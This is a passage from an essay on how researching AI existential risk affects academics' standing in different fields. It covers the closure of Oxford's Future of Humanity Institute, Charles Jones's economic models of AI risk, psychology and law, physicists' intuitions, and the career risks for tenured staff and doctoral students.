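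Price doesn't report in either essay that he lost an invitation or a collaborator over AI. The commentators who wondered about the effect on his reputation were reacting to his writing on cold fusion. He also admits that he likes unpopular views, including the idea that quantum measurements can influence the past, so he may have minded disapproval less than most people would. His account is good evidence that the topic had a poor reputation in 2012, but it doesn't show how the same interest would have affected a lecturer.

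### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The closure of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, is the best-documented case of friction between existential risk researchers and a home discipline. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

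According to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom reported that Oxford gave a different reason, saying it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and that his offensive old email had nothing to do with the decision. The university had suspended him while it investigated the email, and concluded in August 2023 that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. In public, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews its research structures and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work.

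The hiring freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and the email became public, so neither can have started the dispute. Ough's interviews suggest more ordinary causes. FHI wanted to hire quickly and work with outside organisations, and the university moved slowly. Staff once counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into their account, and began using "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work. The university criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. The faculty also ended up paying for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The student newspaper Cherwell quotes a former researcher on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but also FHI's admission that it had not invested enough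 in university politics.

The philosophers' low opinion of FHI may have contributed. An academic in another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to have much regard for it. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, thought the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, which any host department might resent, whatever the institute studied.

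GPI is a rough comparison for FHI, since it also worked on existential risk at Oxford, had close ties to effective altruism and dealt with the same faculty. Ough calls it "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible". It outlasted FHI by 15 months, which suggests that the philosophers could tolerate the topic when it came in a form they recognised. GPI gave no reason for closing, so we can't tell whether hostility played a part.

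Most of this evidence comes from FHI's side, because the faculty's chair declined to comment and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with its public statement. From what is known, a bad administrative relationship was probably the main cause, and stigma around AI risk a minor one at most.

### Economics

Economists can write about extinction by weighing its risk against economic benefits. In "The A.I. Dilemma", published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, Charles Jones of Stanford compares the faster growth AI might bring with the chance that it kills everyone. Jones was already well known for his research on long-run growth and has been a co-editor of *Econometrica*, a top economics journal. Extra consumption adds less to people's well-being as they get richer, so cautious people would accept only a small risk of extinction in return for more consumption. If AI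 also helps people live longer, the years gained count directly against the years lost to extinction, and much larger risks can become worth taking. Colleagues who dislike alarmists will find it hard to call Jones one, because his model sometimes favors accepting the risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) estimates what society should pay for protection. He uses a standard value of life of $10 million, at which a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that is $5,000 a year for each person, or about 5% of American GDP. The right amount depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk, but in most of the cases Jones modelled, at least 1% of GDP a year was justified. This held even when he placed no value on the welfare of future generations, so readers can accept the calculation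 without accepting longtermism.

Economists may still reject the assumed probability that AI will kill everyone, because they have no special knowledge of how likely that is. In slides for a July 2025 meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the leading American network of research economists, Jones pointed to warnings from Hinton and from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A colleague who thinks the companies exaggerate the danger for their own purposes would find the warnings from the three company heads unhelpful.

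The NBER has since included the paper in a volume on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Jones told the New York Times (*An Economist Asked, How Much Should We Spend to Avoid the A.I*, 2025) that the question at first struck him as "too open-ended" for standard economics. Many economists may share this doubt about method, which a working model addresses better than a letter signed by Turing Award winners.

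Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia also made his name on another subject, financial crises. He wrote his doctorate on them and was in high demand after the crash of 2008. In the Complexity Science Hub's *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, he explains that progress in image recognition made him take human-level AI seriously, and that the birth of his first child in 2015 committed him to studying it. He now directs an initiative on the economics of transformative AI and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. Critics could accuse him of serving technology companies because of the council seat. But most of his subject is growth, wages and jobs, which economists would study whatever they thought of extinction risk from AI.

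### Psychology and law

Psychologists can study people's beliefs about human extinction without predicting it themselves. GPI's list includes a 2019 paper in *Scientific Reports* on how morally bad people judge human extinction to be. The paper would be sound psychology whether or not the danger is real.

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, applied the same approach to people who warn of disasters. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks. They expected to be called alarmist and blamed for wasting society's resources if the disaster didn't happen. Their fear has some basis, since someone who correctly warns of a 5% risk will look wrong 19 times out of 20. The result concerns the blame people expect, though, and real audiences may be more forgiving.

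Testimony about how psychologists react comes from a reader of *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn's account of his conversations. This reader, who found that faculty members' reactions followed their politics, also said that libertarians responded to worries about censorship and military misuse. He talked mostly to people in the behavioural and biological sciences, including psychology, anthropology and behaviour genetics. He found that most academics came to the subject through films, and he had learned to start from a film they liked instead of apologising for it, which is nearly the opposite of the usual advice.

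Many of his colleagues study human values and were excited to hear that AI should be aligned with those values, but they asked whether AI safety insiders would respect their expertise. He had to answer "Probably not", because the field requires technical knowledge of machine learning. A psychologist who moves into alignment could therefore lose credit in psychology without gaining much in the new field. Some funders are trying to change this. A staff member of the PIBBSS fellowship replied that it exists to bring in researchers from other disciplines, and the UK AI Security Institute has invited proposals from several of them through its Alignment Project. Psychology departments are also used to valuing government grants, which have no tie to effective altruism.

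Legal scholars can ask who should pay for a disaster caused by an AI system, or what a regulator should require in advance, without first showing that a disaster is likely. Lawyers already do this for nuclear power stations. Students edit most American law reviews, so a sceptical professor is less able to block an article than a referee in economics, but the professor still votes on appointments.

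### Physics and mathematics

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes coming to doubt his own work on AI. He spent much of 2011 to 2015 on AI and wrote a book on neural networks, but later in the decade he began to doubt that he should have done so. He considered changing career, becoming an activist against AI and taking his book offline, and he calls this conflict with his past work "sometimes gut-wrenching". He is at the Astera Institute, a private research organisation, where no physics department decides his future.

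Nielsen thinks disciplines react differently because expert training gives people intuitions that take thousands of hours to acquire. Physicists and chemists learn how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter, so they find it easier to believe that somebody will one day discover a cheap and simple way to cause a catastrophe. He suspects that many economists dismiss existential risk because they lack this intuition, and concedes that physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. He offers no data. Training is no guarantee, since Admiral William Leahy, Nielsen's own example of a failed prediction, had taught physics and chemistry but was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Jones, an economist, takes the risk seriously but relied on other people's estimates of its size, which fits Nielsen's theory fairly well.

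Natural scientists may also want more detail about how AI could cause extinction than anyone can give them. When Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about the bomb, they could explain which materials would split and why. Nielsen points out that if people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take a superhuman intelligence. People who do think of a convincing route are rightly hesitant to publish it. A physicist who asks for the mechanism and gets a general argument may conclude that no mechanism exists.

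Scientists can also worry about catastrophe and still rank AI low among the risks. Price met a Cambridge zoologist who was most afraid of designer bacteria and thought AI risk comparatively far-fetched, though he admitted he was no expert. Mathematicians care less about why someone proved a theorem than whether the proof works, so a mathematician can probably contribute to alignment without colleagues knowing or caring what she thinks about extinction.

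The table compares the fields, with machine learning as a reference point. The likely objections are informed guesses, because nobody has surveyed each field about them.

| Field | What earns standing | Likely main objection | Respected insiders who have written on the risk | Published in the field's own journals or conferences | First-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Experiments and conference papers | Science fiction, hype | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Technical safety work, often | Hobbhahn, Krueger, Saphra |
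| Philosophy | Papers in selective journals | Ties to effective altruism, or not really philosophy | Bostrom, Price, Thorstad (as a critic) | Yes, on both sides | Price, former FHI staff |
| Economics | Formal models | No reliable probabilities | Jones, Korinek | Yes | Jones and Korinek, on their reasons |
| Psychology | Experiments | Alarmism | Caviola | Yes, on attitudes to extinction | One reader's comment on Hobbhahn's post |
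| Physics | Theory and experiment | No detailed mechanism | Rees, Nielsen | Mostly outside their scope | Nielsen, on his own doubts |

### What a permanent post protects

Price, Jones and Korinek all had secure reputations before they took up AI risk, so we can't learn much from their experience about researchers who are still building their reputations.

In the United States, a university can normally dismiss a tenured professor only for serious misconduct or in a financial emergency, so she won't lose her job if she starts writing about extinction. But her colleagues still decide whom to invite to conferences, referee her grant applications and advise students on choosing a supervisor. If they steer the best applicants elsewhere, her research suffers, and she may never learn why. Students who do join her take on more risk than she does, because hiring committees will judge their dissertations.

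FHI's staff were exposed in a similar way. They worked on temporary contracts, so the faculty could close the institute without dismissing anyone. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, heard about the closure from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. Bostrom had tried to protect his staff from teaching and, increasingly, from the pressure to publish in traditional ways. That gave them time for questions others weren't asking, but it left some of them with less of the teaching and publishing record that a philosophy department values. Well-known researchers found other posts. Toby Ord stayed in Oxford at the Oxford Martin School, and Anders Sandberg joined a new centre for research on the long-term future.

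Tenure may also free fewer researchers to work on AI existential risk than one would expect. Hobbhahn found professors more dismissive than students, so those with the most freedom to take up the subject may be the least inclined to. Among NIH researchers, Kempner found no difference in seniority between those who censored themselves and those emboldened by controversy. People who have spent years learning which topics to avoid may keep avoiding them after tenure.

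### Why doctoral students have the most at stake

Even a mild prejudice against work on AI extinction can do real damage when it applies repeatedly to the same person. A doctoral student who wants an academic career still has to get a postdoctoral post, a faculty job, a large grant and tenure. Suppose, for illustration, that working on AI extinction cuts her chance at each stage by a tenth. Her chance of getting through all four then falls by about a third, since 0.9⁴ is 0.66. For a tenured professor who has only the grant still to win, the chance falls by a tenth.

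The students Hobbhahn met seemed to understand this. They feared that they couldn't publish on AI safety, and many had already committed to a topic that left them no safe route into the field. He had most success when he suggested a short step from what they already did, such as moving from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, to designing better rewards. But their caution is only evidence that they expected a penalty in their field, and some may have been wrong.

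Hobbhahn was a doctoral student when he became known in some European circles as "the AI safety guy". The label seems to have helped him, as curious strangers wrote to him or started conversations. A student has less reputation to lose and more time to build a new one. Most decisions about a student's career are also still to come, and colleagues may think better of the subject by then. Someone who began a doctorate on alignment in 2019 would have applied for jobs after ChatGPT and the 2023 statements. But the timing can also be unlucky, as it was for people who tied themselves to effective altruism just before FTX collapsed.

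GPI's record in economics is mildly encouraging. The institute ran a programme for people preparing for doctoral study and lists 14 placements for its alumni, including two at Chicago and others at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. These departments evidently didn't consider time at an institute close to effective altruism disqualifying. However, GPI doesn't report how many people applied without success. Its economists also worked on population and on evaluating aid programmes, so some of the 14 may never have written about extinction.

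Junior researchers can also offend people within existential risk studies. Two scholars who published a critique of the field's methods wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders linked to effective altruism would then refuse to fund them. Thorstad seems to have fared better, at least in print, since he published his criticisms while working at GPI. A tenured philosopher can risk annoying either her department or her funders, but a postdoc whose salary comes from one and whose next job depends on the other has to worry about both.
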